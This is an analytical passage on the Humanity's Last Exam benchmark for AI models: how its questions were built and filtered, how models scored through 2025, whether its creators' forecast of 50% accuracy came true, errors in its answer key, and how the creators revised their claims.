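# What the creators of Humanity's Last Exam predicted and claimed about its saturation

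## The exam and how models scored at its release

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a 2,500-question test for AI models. It covers over a hundred subjects, from mathematics and physics to law, classics and ballet, and each question has one official answer. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, built the exam and released it in January 2025. Every model in their first published results scored below 10%. In the accompanying paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) nevertheless thought it plausible that models could pass 50% by the end of 2025. How bold that forecast was, and how much a high score would mean, depends a good deal on how the questions were chosen.

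### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. Once the best models all score about the same, near the top of the scale, developers and regulators learn very little from another result, and researchers call the benchmark saturated.

People use the word "saturation" loosely. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are both statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are bunched together but still far from that level, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better generation of models may spread them out again.

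To measure this across 60 text benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio, R. Their saturation index, exp(−R²), is 1 when the top five scores are identical and falls towards 0 as R grows. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, for an index of 0.92. On HLE, the gap was 11.4 points, with a standard error of about 9.3 points, so R was 1.23 and the index was 0.22, which counts as low. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more (high or very high saturation), including 14 that scored 0.9 or more.

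The index is cruder than the definition because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't separate saturation from stagnation by itself. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, got 0.99 although its top models scored only about 79%. The 29 therefore probably include some benchmarks that are stagnant rather than saturated. HLE's low rating likewise reflects how far apart the leading models were on the scores then available, not how far they were from 100%.

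HLE was prompted by the saturation of MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in September 2020. MMLU has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and for years it was a standard way to compare language models. By the time HLE was released, the leading models scored above 90% on MMLU. At that level, a new model that makes half as many mistakes as the old one gains at most five points, and a model with a new ability may gain nothing, because the test has no questions hard enough to show it.

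### Who made it, and how

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has said that the idea came from a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought the existing tests were too easy. According to systems-analysis.ru's wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, Musk called the questions "undergrad level" and wanted problems "a world-class expert could do". The same article gives the working title as something like "The Last Stand", which the makers dropped for a name they found less apocalyptic. Long Phan, the paper's first author, worked on the exam with Hendrycks at the Center. Summer Yue, Scale AI's research director, and Alexandr Wang, then its chief executive, led the work at Scale AI. Hendrycks was also an adviser to the company, according to The Star's *When AI passes this test, look out* (2025), a syndicated New York Times column.

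On 16 September 2024 these organisers put out a worldwide call for the hardest questions people could write. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries had questions included in the exam. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. According to Scale AI, they were competing for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and for the option of co-authorship on the paper.

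Questions for HLE had to be original, precise and hard to look up, with answers short enough for a machine to check. The organisers rejected requests for proofs or explanations, matters of opinion, ethical questions and anything to do with weapons of mass destruction. HLE therefore contains only closed-ended questions and leaves out much of the work academics do.

Before anyone could submit a question, the organisers' system tested it on several leading models. Every question went to GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. Questions without an image also went to two more OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with a free-form answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, the organisers allowed one model to be right because it could have guessed correctly. Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000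 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test.

Human reviewers then assessed the questions in two rounds. In the first, reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field scored each question from 0 to 5 and sent comments to the contributor, who could then improve it. Each question got one to three reviews. In the second, the organisers and a smaller group of reviewers whose earlier work had impressed them chose which questions to include. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, which let some wrong answers into the official key. The organisers published most of the accepted questions and kept a private set. If a developer's model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it was probably trained on the public ones.

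The exam initially had 3,000 public questions. After the release, the organisers ran a bounty programme for finding serious errors and recruited students from leading American universities to work through a sample of questions in full. If a model failed a question on its own but got it right with a search tool, someone checked the question by hand and removed it if the answer was easy to find on the web. The count dropped to 2,700 and then to 2,500, where it has stayed. Meanwhile, late contributors submitted thousands more questions, from which the organisers made a second private set.

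### One question, from prompt to grade

About 24% of the final 2,500 questions are multiple choice, with five or more options each. The rest require an exact answer, such as a number, a name or a formula. About 14% include an image that the model has to interpret. Mathematics is by far the largest subject, at 41%.

One of the published sample questions is about hummingbirds. They are the only birds in the order Apodiformes, which also includes swifts, that have a certain pair of small oval bones near the tail. Each is a sesamoid, a bone inside a tendon, like the human kneecap. It lies in the broad sheet of tendon where a muscle that pulls the tail down attaches. The answer must be the number of paired tendons the bone supports.

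The organisers had clear reasons to like this question. A specialist in bird anatomy may know the answer or which dissection to consult, while a clever generalist can't work it out by reasoning. The answer is also a number, so there is nothing to argue about once it is known. But that number is bound to be small and whole, so a model that is only guessing will sometimes get it right.

The model under test must give an explanation, a final answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model picks out the final answer, compares it with the official one and marks it right or wrong. This grader is instructed not to solve the problem itself or argue for a different answer, but it may accept an equivalent form of a formula or a number within a small margin. GPT-4o graded the first results, and o3-mini, a later OpenAI model, graded the revised ones. The explanation earns no marks, so a lucky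 guess scores the same as an answer based on knowledge.

### The first scores

Phan and colleagues published one set of results for the original 3,000 questions and another after cutting the exam to 2,500. The second set is the right comparison for later scores on the 2,500-question exam.

| Model | Accuracy, 3,000 questions | Calibration error, 3,000 questions | Accuracy, 2,500 questions | Calibration error, text-only part of the 2,500 |
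|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 92.5% | 2.7% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3% | 88.9% | 4.1% | 83% |
| o1 | 9.1% | 93.4% | 8.0% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only questions) | 9.4% | 81.8% | 8.5% | 73% |

DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, cannot read images, so its scores cover just the text-only questions. The revised results also include o3-mini, which OpenAI released a few days after the exam. At its high reasoning setting, o3-mini scored 13.4% on the text-only questions, mostly because of its results in mathematics (18.6%) and physics (15.3%). It scored 5.2% in the humanities.

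Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model that states 50% confidence on a set of questions gets half of them right. Errors of 80% or 90% mean that the models were nearly always wrong while stating high confidence nearly every time. Phan and colleagues read this as a sign of hallucination, or making up plausible answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* interprets the measure more cautiously, as capturing only how badly a model estimates its chance of being right after it has answered. The article also notes that HLE, like most tests, gives no credit for "I don't know", so a model maximizes its score by always guessing.

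All of these scores are low partly because of the filter. The organisers threw out the questions that models could answer, then tested models on the rest. Fewer than one in five of the 70,000 attempts passed the filter, and an exam drawn at random from all of them would presumably have produced far higher scores. Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design".

GPT-4o scored above zero on the exact-answer questions, even though it had already failed every one of them, because models do not give the same answer each time. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of 1,000 questions correctly. The filter removes the 100 or so it happens to get right and keeps the 900 or so it gets wrong. If asked those 900 again, the model will get about 90 right without having learned anything. The organisers could have repeated the filtering until the score was close to zero,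 but they chose to keep questions that models sometimes guess correctly.

The multiple-choice questions show how strong the effect is. They make up 24% of the exam, so blind guessing among five options would earn 4.8% of the total score (somewhat less where there are more options). GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below that on the whole exam because the filter had selected questions on which the models tended to choose wrong options, not because they were worse than chance at academic questions in general. Selection also affects calibration. Even a model whose confidence is justified on ordinary questions will look overconfident on questions selected because it failed them, although a gap of 80 or 90 points is too large for selection alone to explain.

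The questions were hard for the models of the day generally, including those the organisers had not used to filter them, so the filter doesn't fully explain the low scores. Of the models not used in the filtering, xAI's Grok 2 got only 3.2% on the text-only questions, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking got 6.6%, less than o1, which was used. These results can't show how much of the difficulty came from the subject matter and how much from the filter, because nobody published scores on the questions that the filter rejected.

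For the same reason, Phan and colleagues warned that small changes close to zero "are not strongly indicative of progress". The gap between GPT-4o's 2.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 4.1% is about 35 questions out of 2,500, and at that level many of the right answers may be guesses. Scores also shifted when the exam was revised, which gives an idea of the noise. GPT-4o lost 0.6 points and o1 lost 1.1, although only the question set and the grader had changed. A later model's one-point gain over o1 would therefore have been very weak evidence of progress, whereas a score of 30% or 40% could not have been luck.

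## What the January 2025 paper predicted, and what it said a high score would mean

In a short paragraph near the end of the paper, headed "Future Model Performance", Phan and colleagues gave their forecast and explained what high accuracy would and would not demonstrate. They noted that on earlier benchmarks, models had gone "from near-zero to near-perfect performance in a short timeframe". Given how fast AI was developing, they wrote, "it is plausible that models could exceed 50% accuracy" on the exam by the end of 2025. This wording is from the first version; a later one dropped the forecast.

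### How firm the forecast was

The forecast commits Phan and colleagues to very little. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance can honestly say it is plausible that it could happen, and so can someone who gives it 80%. The Brier score, a common way to judge forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If no model passed 50% in time, the 20% forecast would score 0.04 and the 80% forecast 0.64. Phan and colleagues gave no probability, so nobody can score their forecast. A miss wouldn't refute it either, since plausible things often fail to happen.

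They also didn't specify what would count as passing 50%, including whether the model could search the web or run code, whether it had to answer the questions with images or only the text-only subset, and whether a developer could report its own score, perhaps for an unreleased model. These choices can change a score a lot. Within three weeks of the release, OpenAI's deep research, an agent that searches the web, had scored 26.6%, as McKenna (2025) reported in *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam*. Without tools, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had scored about 9%, though part of the difference came from deep research's stronger underlying model.

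*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), one of the two works that Phan and colleagues cited as precedents, described a contest with stricter conditions than the HLE forecast, which specified no limit on computing power. The contest used ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. The grand prize of $600,000 was for the first team to score 85% on 100 private puzzles, using a single graphics processor for under 12 hours with no internet access. Chollet and colleagues argued that a system that searches for answers can always score higher with more computing power, so a score means little unless the amount used is also stated.

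The organisers were more cautious still in their own announcement, which does not include the 50% figure. In that statement, from Scale AI, Hendrycks said, "We can't predict how quickly the models will advance," and, of the questions the models still could not answer, "We will see how long that lasts." eWeek's *Can AI Pass Humanity's Ultimate Intelligence Test?* (2025) reported that Hendrycks "suspects" scores could pass 50% by the end of the year, which is slightly stronger than "plausible". But eWeek also said the exam poses moral dilemmas and problems with no single correct answer, both of which the organisers had ruled out, so its use of "suspects" is poor evidence of what Hendrycks said.

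The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"* said the developers "predict AI systems will correctly answer more than 50 percent" of the questions by late 2025. The paper's wording was "it is plausible that models could". The article thus turned a stated possibility into a prediction that a top score of 45% would falsify.

The original wording was still informative, because the exam's creators were warning that models might answer half the questions correctly within a year. Every model then scored below 10%, so readers might otherwise have expected the exam to remain difficult for years.

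### The precedents and the pace

The top score had to rise by about 3.7 points a month to get from o1's 9.1% to 50% in a little over eleven months, or by 3.8 points a month starting from the 8.0% that o1 got on the revised exam. The paper's two precedents support such a rise less strongly than its sentence about "near-zero to near-perfect" implies.

Scores on *GPQA* (Rein and Bowman, 2023) started well above zero. The benchmark has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%, and the best GPT-4 system tested in the paper got 39%. Scores then rose quickly. People who held or were studying for doctorates in the relevant subject scored 65%, and according to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, HLE was built partly because leading models had reached or passed human level on GPQA.

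The ARC Prize report fits even less well. The best score on ARC-AGI was 20% in 2020, 33% at the start of 2024 and 55.5% when the contest closed that November, and Chollet and colleagues called the benchmark "unbeaten". Phan and colleagues were probably thinking of OpenAI's December 2024 preview of its o3 model, which scored so high that, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the benchmark was approaching saturation. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 5%. The rise between the two models is close to "near-zero to near-perfect" within a year, although the preview used a very large amount of computing power, and the o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting.

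Hendrycks offered a better example in the Scale AI announcement. When he released MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, in 2021, the best model scored less than 10%. Three years later models scored above 90%. Scores tend to move slowly near the bottom and top of a scale and faster in the middle, so comparing the odds of a right answer is fairer than comparing percentage points. On MATH the odds went from about one right for every nine wrong to nine right for every one wrong. That is an 81-fold change in 36 months, or a little under fourfold in eleven months at a steady rate. For the top score on HLE to reach 50% by the end of 2025, the odds had to rise tenfold, from one right for every ten wrong to one for one. At MATH's pace, it would have been about 28% at the end of 2025 and would have reached 50% around August 2026.

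So the forecast needed models to improve much faster on HLE than they had on MATH. It seems reasonable to have called that "plausible" a few weeks after the o3 preview. Others were bolder. McKenna quoted Frank Downing of the investment firm ARK Invest, who wrote in February 2025 that HLE "could be saturated within the next 12 months". Deep research had already scored 26.6% by then, but if saturation means 90%, the odds of a correct answer still had to rise about 25-fold in a year.

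### What high accuracy would show

Phan and colleagues were much firmer in saying that a high score would show "expert-level performance" on closed-ended questions with checkable answers, as well as "cutting-edge scientific knowledge". Their argument rests on how they made the exam. Specialists wrote the questions, sometimes from unpublished research, and other specialists reviewed them. A simple search does not turn up the answers. A model that gets most of them right is therefore doing what the specialists can do on questions of this kind.

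Phan and colleagues reported no human score on HLE to define "expert-level" performance. GPQA has one, the 65% that Rein and Bowman's experts got. It isn't obvious who should sit HLE, since a bird anatomist might get the hummingbird question and then fail nearly all of the mathematics. A model reaches expert level at quite a low score if it is compared with any one person, but 50% is probably well below what a panel of specialists would score if each answered in their own field.

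Hendrycks seems to have had the individual person in mind. McKenna paraphrases him as saying that once models score over 50%, it is safe to say humans "have met their match in this regard". The next line in the article, about a clock ticking towards human-level AI, is McKenna's own. The paper's claim is more cautious, since it refers to "high accuracy" and never defines 50% as high.

A model can also get a high total score while being weak in some subjects. Mathematics made up 42% of the original 3,000 questions. A model that answered all the mathematics questions correctly would need only about 14% of the remaining questions to reach 50% overall, and one that answered four fifths of them correctly would need about 28%. Neither model would be an expert in classics or ecology. Supporting the claim for a particular subject requires the score in that subject.

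Phan and colleagues said that questions typically needed graduate-level expertise or tested highly specific knowledge, such as "trivia, local customs". The Decoder reported that the AI specialist Niels Rogge considered memorising obscure facts less valuable than practical ability. In people, though, knowing an obscure fact is often good evidence of ability. Hardly anyone learns which tendons a hummingbird's tail bone supports without spending years on bird anatomy, and those years also teach a person how to dissect, which papers to distrust and when a specimen is odd. A language model may have learned the fact from a single sentence in its training text without gaining any of those skills, so a right answer is much weaker evidence of wider skill in a model than in a person.

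How far this damages the claim depends on the exam question. A model can't recall the answer to an unpublished mathematics problem, so it has to work it out or guess. Phan and colleagues also claimed that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, which is less than expertise. According to a University of Sydney article (2026), rising scores show only that models have improved at "the kinds of questions the exam contains". This objection nearly restates the paper's own claim. The phrase "cutting-edge scientific knowledge" is harder to defend, because a question about local customs doesn't test it and a model with web access may have looked up the science rather than known it.

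### What it would not show

Phan and colleagues added that a high score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work. Their reason was that HLE consists of structured academic problems and does not test open-ended research or creative problem-solving.

This is a good reason. Whoever writes an exam question has already done much of a researcher's job by picking a question worth asking, making sure it has an answer and stating what is needed to find it. A researcher has to do this without an answer key, and may discover after six months that the question was the wrong one. HLE has no items that test whether a model would notice it was working on the wrong question.

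Phan and colleagues argued that a high score on HLE doesn't necessarily indicate research ability. Research ability doesn't require a high score either, since a good experimental biologist who has run a laboratory for decades would still fail most of HLE.

The word "alone", however, can be read to mean that a high HLE score is some evidence of research ability but not enough to infer it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can do research on its own, that any such model would score highly on HLE, and that half of the models that can't do research would score highly too. After seeing a high score, the observer should raise the 20% to about 33%, so the model is still more likely than not to be unable to do research. Adding a record of successful independent projects could change that conclusion. The Decoder's version, that a high score "wouldn't prove" AGI, is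 a weaker denial, because evidence can be strong without being proof.

Whether HLE bears on AGI depends on how AGI is defined. Chollet and colleagues define it as a system that efficiently acquires new skills and solves problems it was neither designed nor trained for. By that definition, an exam in specialist knowledge is a poor test of AGI. Their own puzzles need no specialist knowledge. When researchers gave each public evaluation puzzle to ten online workers, 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one worker.

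Kevin Zhou, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a related objection in a New York Times interview quoted by The Decoder. He saw "a big gulf" between passing exams and doing physics for a living. The paper had already granted most of this. But Zhou also said that even an AI that can answer the questions "might not be ready to help in research", and helping requires far less than working autonomously. A model that finds an error in a physicist's derivation has helped, even if it could never have chosen the problem. If high-scoring models turn out to be useful assistants, Zhou's worry will look misplaced, but that won't contradict the paper's claim about autonomous research.

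### The last academic exam

Playing on the exam's name, Phan and colleagues wrote that HLE "may be the last academic exam we need to give to models", but is "far from the last benchmark for AI". The word "need" is important because once models answer expert-written questions at expert level, a harder set of short-answer questions would add little, and the open questions about AI would concern what such exams leave out.

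Some of the publicity was less modest. In the launch announcement, Summer Yue of Scale AI called HLE "what might be the ultimate test". Scale Labs describes it more narrowly as the last academic exam "of its kind". The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, relayed the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's view that HLE is very likely the last general-knowledge benchmark that humans will write and score, because any harder one would need AI to write the questions. The paper did not make this claim about what people are able to write, and part of it was already out of date, since a model scores the answers on HLE.

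For future benchmarks, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested testing how well an AI system could do the job of an intern. He thought this would measure general progress better than academic questions do. It would also be much harder to build, because academic questions are easy to write and mark, unlike an intern's tasks.

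## Whether any model passed 50% by the end of 2025

No model correctly answered more than half of the full exam without tools in 2025. The best score on the organisers' leaderboard was 37.5%. With tools allowed, xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI each reported slightly more than 50% on the text-only questions, and OpenAI reported 50.0% in December. Phan and colleagues hadn't said which test conditions would count, so whether their forecast came true depends on the conditions chosen.

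### Scores without tools

The organisers' tests are the fairest basis for comparison because the organisers gave every model all 2,500 public questions, with the same prompt and the same grader. On their leaderboard of 7 August 2025, Phan and colleagues listed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 21.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5, released that day, at 25.3%, about three times o1's score on the same questions.

A bigger jump came in November with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think* lists it at 37.5%, a figure that Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) attributes to Scale AI's leaderboard. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reported that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, measured 37%. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced a score of 41.0% for a mode of the model that explores several lines of reasoning in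 parallel. This seems to have been the highest unaided score of the year, but Google measured it itself.

A score of 37.5% meant the odds of a right answer were six times those in o1's original result. That was more than the roughly fourfold rise that MATH's pace would have produced, but less than the tenfold rise needed for the forecast to come true.

### Scores with tools

OpenAI's deep research had already scored 26.6% in February with web search, and tools made more difference as models got better at using them. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, tools added about 5 points to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score and 4 to o3's, another OpenAI model. By December, they added 11 points to GPT-5.2 Thinking's score and 17 to GPT-5.1 Thinking's, according to the scores in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025).

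The organisers had tried to remove questions that were easy to look up, using OpenAI and Perplexity search tools from early 2025. Later systems could search for much longer, so they might well find answers that a quick search missed. Moonshot AI, for instance, gave its K2 Thinking model up to 120 steps per question.

The first claim to have passed 50% came on 9 July. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) called Grok 4 Heavy "the first model to score 50%" on HLE. It scored 50.7% on the text-only subset, with Python and internet access. On the full set with tools, Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4% and the ordinary Grok 4 scored 38.6%, according to Beebom's *Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Models Set New Benchmark Records*. The article on Grok 4's questionable behavior says the 44.4% was scored without tools, but that is probably a mistake, because xAI labelled its full-set chart "with Python and Internet tools". Without tools,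 Grok 4 scored 25.4%, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*.

Leaving out the image questions clearly raised the score, but it may not explain the whole difference between 44.4% and 50.7%. Scores of 50.7% on the text-only questions and 44.4% overall would mean that Grok 4 Heavy got only about 6% of the image questions right. The ordinary Grok 4 scored 41.0% on text-only questions and 38.6% overall, which implies about 24% on image questions. It seems unlikely that the stronger system would be so much worse with images, so xAI may have used different settings for the two Heavy tests, such as more computing power for the text-only one.

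Moonshot AI's K2 Thinking scored 44.9% in November with search, Python and web browsing, according to Kimi, the company's product site. NVIDIA says this was on the text-only questions and also lists a score of 51.0% in "Heavy Mode", presumably on the same subset. Heavy Mode makes eight attempts at each question in parallel and combines them into one answer, which is much stricter than giving credit if any of the eight is right. The score is legitimate for a system that submits a single answer, but the system does roughly eight times the work. *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a commentary on the release, reports an outside result of only 23.9%, probably because that test allowed no tools.

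On 11 December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 36.6% without tools and 50.0% with search and Python. OpenAI didn't say whether it used the full question set, but it probably did, since Kimi describes OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 scores (24.8% without tools and 35.2% with them) as full-set results.

| Month in 2025 | Model | Tested by | Questions | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
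| February | Deep research | OpenAI | Original 3,000-question exam | – | 26.6% |
| July | Grok 4 | xAI | Full set | 25.4% | 38.6% |
| July | Grok 4 Heavy | xAI | Full set | – | 44.4% |
| July | Grok 4 Heavy | xAI | Text-only | – | 50.7% |
| August | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Organisers | Full set | 21.6% | – |
| August | GPT-5 | Organisers | Full set | 25.3% | – |
| November | K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Text-only | – | 44.9% |
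| November | K2 Thinking, Heavy Mode | Moonshot AI | Probably text-only | – | 51.0% |
| November | Gemini 3 Pro | Organisers | Full set | 37.5% | – |
| November | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Google | Not specified | 41.0% | – |
| December | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | Probably full set | 36.6% | 50.0% |

All the scores of 50% or more come from developers testing their own models, and other testers sometimes got lower scores. Grok 4 scored 38.6% on the text-only questions when Moonshot AI tested it, compared with 41.0% when xAI did. Moonshot AI is a competitor and may not have used Grok 4 as well as xAI could. Still, a drop of that size would put Grok 4 Heavy below 50%.

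### Whether the forecast came true

If the forecast meant an unaided model on the full set, it failed. That is the most natural reading, because the paper printed the forecast beside unaided scores, which covered the full set for every model that could read images. The top score was 12.5 points below 50% on the organisers' leaderboard, or 9 points below if Google's own figure for Deep Think counts. More than a month later, on 12 February 2026, Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) still gave 48.4% as the highest score.

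If tools were allowed on the full set, the forecast narrowly failed, judging by OpenAI's reported score of 50.0%. The forecast was that models could "exceed" 50%. Assuming OpenAI ran all 2,500 questions once, a score that rounds to 50.0% means 1,249, 1,250 or 1,251 right answers, and only 1,251 is more than half.

If any reported configuration counts, the forecast came true on 9 July, less than six months after HLE's release. K2 Thinking's Heavy Mode also passed 50% in November.

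Differences this small are weak evidence of a difference in ability. If the questions are a random sample of all those that experts might have written, a score of 50% on 2,500 questions has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,500), or 1 percentage point, and a 95% margin of about plus or minus 2 points. The same formula, applied to GPT-5's score, gives the leaderboard's margin of 1.7 points. On the roughly 2,150 text-only questions, the margin is about 2.1 points, so Grok 4 Heavy's result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 48.6% to 52.8%.

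The forecast, though, was about accuracy on HLE, whose questions are fixed, so only variation between runs can change whether a model passes 50%. This variation is smaller than the variation from drawing new questions, because a model gets many questions right every time and many others wrong every time. If 500 of the 2,500 questions were coin flips for a model and its answers to the rest never changed, its scores would mostly stay within 0.9 percentage points of its average. That is still enough variation for GPT-5.2 Pro to score above 50% in one run and below it in another.

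### Access to the public questions

Phan and colleagues list the models released before HLE separately, under the heading "Pre-Release Models". The developers of those models couldn't have trained on the published exam, but developers of later models could download the public questions and answers. Developers can also train on the questions unintentionally, because copies spread across the web and end up in training data.

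A model with web access can also find the answers during the test. K2 Thinking's score rose from 44.9% to 51.3%, a difference of about 140 text-only questions, when Moonshot AI did not block Hugging Face, a site that hosts the HLE dataset. Moonshot reported 44.9% as the official score and disclosed the higher one in a footnote. The 51.3% shouldn't count towards the forecast because the model could have found answers online, even though it is the highest score anyone reported for 2025. Google also blocked such sites in its tests with tools in early 2026.

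Neither xAI nor OpenAI mentioned a block in its announcement. That doesn't show that their models found any answers, but Grok 4 Heavy was only about 15 questions above half, so finding about that many answers could have put it over 50%.

Scores on the private questions would have helped show how much exposure had raised the unaided scores, but the organisers were not reporting any in August 2025. Exposure is unlikely to explain most of the rise. A model that had memorised the answer key would score far above 37.5%, and models were also improving quickly on tests with unpublished questions. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles whose test items are not openly available, OpenAI's score rose from 17.6% with GPT-5.1 Thinking to 52.9% with GPT-5.2 Thinking.

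### Errors in the answer key

Errors in the official answers lowered every model's score, including any that exposure may have inflated. On 23 July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory that builds AI for science, published an audit concluding that about 29% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong or misleading. It checked the answers against published research using AI analysis and human review, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

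HLE was especially prone to such errors because of how the organisers filtered questions. If a contributor's answer is wrong, a model that solves the question correctly appears to fail it, so the question looks hard and passes the filter. Suppose that 3% of the roughly 70,000 attempted questions, or 2,100, had wrong answers. Nearly all of these would pass, while only 13,000 questions passed in total. They would make up about 16% of what the human reviewers saw, and with a five-minute limit on checking, the reviewers would have let many of them through.

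Phan and colleagues replied in an appendix to a later version of the paper. They estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public questions from an audit of 200 of them. A targeted review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%. They said this would rise to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if one dissenting reviewer were enough to reject an answer. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that supported the official answer. Some questions also draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which a literature search may not confirm.

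This is a reasonable defence of the lower number, but 18% is still nearly one question in five. A contributor's unpublished experience is also a weak basis for marking a model wrong. A disagreement rate is not quite an error rate, because the dissenting expert may be mistaken, or all the experts may accept a wrong answer. With a sample of 200, the 15.4% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

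In a larger check, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. They used outside experts and repeated attempts by several AI models, and the team's own experts made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain.

The number of right answers could be higher than 668, because many revisions only fixed the formatting or changed the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. A better estimate from the published results is that the team changed the problem or the answer in about 26% of the text-only subset. Correcting the exam raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 7.8 points across the subset and by 29.9 points on the changed questions. Since the other questions stayed the same, the ratio of these gains gives the proportion that changed. GPT-5.2's gains of 10.0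 and 38.0 points imply the same proportion.

One corrected question was about a technique in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. It asked how often the drafts would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The official answer was less than 100%, because the two jobs use slightly different calculations on the hardware and rounding can produce different results. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is right in theory. But the contributor may have been thinking of real machines, where the original answer is defensible, so it isn't clear that the change fixed an error.

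The team also used AI models to check answers and suggest repairs, which could have biased the revised answer key towards answers that models tend to give. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on the revised questions but 43.3% on the whole corrected subset. The gap might reflect this bias, or many of the revised questions might never have been hard and got into HLE because their original answers were wrong.

If 15% of the answer key is wrong and a model never matches a wrong answer, a perfect solver scores 85%. A raw score of 50% then means that the model got 50/85, or about 59%, of the sound questions right. If it matches one in ten of the wrong answers, 1.5 of its 50 points come from bad questions and the figure falls to 57%. A ceiling near 85% would make it hard to believe Live Science's statement that human experts score around 90% in their own fields.

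Under the same assumptions, counting only the sound questions raises Gemini 3 Pro's score from 37.5% to 44% and Deep Think's from 41.0% to 48%. Zhai and colleagues tested this directly and found a similar increase for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 40.4% on the original text-only questions and 48.2% on the corrected ones. They did not test Deep Think, but it might have passed 50% on a corrected exam without tools.

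## What the creators said and changed as scores rose, and how their reading has held up

The organisers submitted their paper to the journal Nature in May 2025, and Nature accepted it on 25 November. The version published online on 28 January 2026, four weeks after the forecast's deadline, no longer included the forecast.

### The Nature version

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium signed *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They kept the remark that models had gone from near-zero to near-perfect scores on earlier benchmarks but cut, without explanation, the 50% forecast that followed it.

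They also toned down the language about finality. The preprint called HLE the "final closed-ended academic benchmark", while the Nature abstract calls it "an expert-level closed-ended academic benchmark". They removed the line about the last academic exam that models would need. The full title now appears only once in the main text, as what HLE was "originally defined as", and the organisers use the initials from then on.

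The creators kept their interpretation of a high score almost word for word, including the caveat about research ability and AGI. They now cite *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, when they mention AGI, but they don't give its definition. They also added that HLE is meant to "hasten the transition" to benchmarks of "more dynamic and open-ended AI capabilities".

The organisers' statement that present-day models "achieve very low accuracy on HLE" was out of date when it was published. Their own results table already had GPT-5 at 25.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro had since reached 37.5% on their leaderboard. The discussion below the statement looks ahead to saturation.

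In the article, the organisers also analysed how accuracy varies with the length of a model's reasoning. Accuracy rose steadily with each doubling in length up to about 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), then fell. The organisers concluded that a larger reasoning budget is not always best. That may be right, but models probably write the most on harder questions, which could also explain why the longest answers were less accurate.

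In October 2026 the free preprint still had the older text, including the 50% forecast, the "final" benchmark wording and the last-exam line. Its appendix covers the later audit of the answer key, so Phan and colleagues had revised the preprint since January 2025. The organisers therefore had two accounts of HLE in circulation, one with a forecast and one without.

### What they have said since

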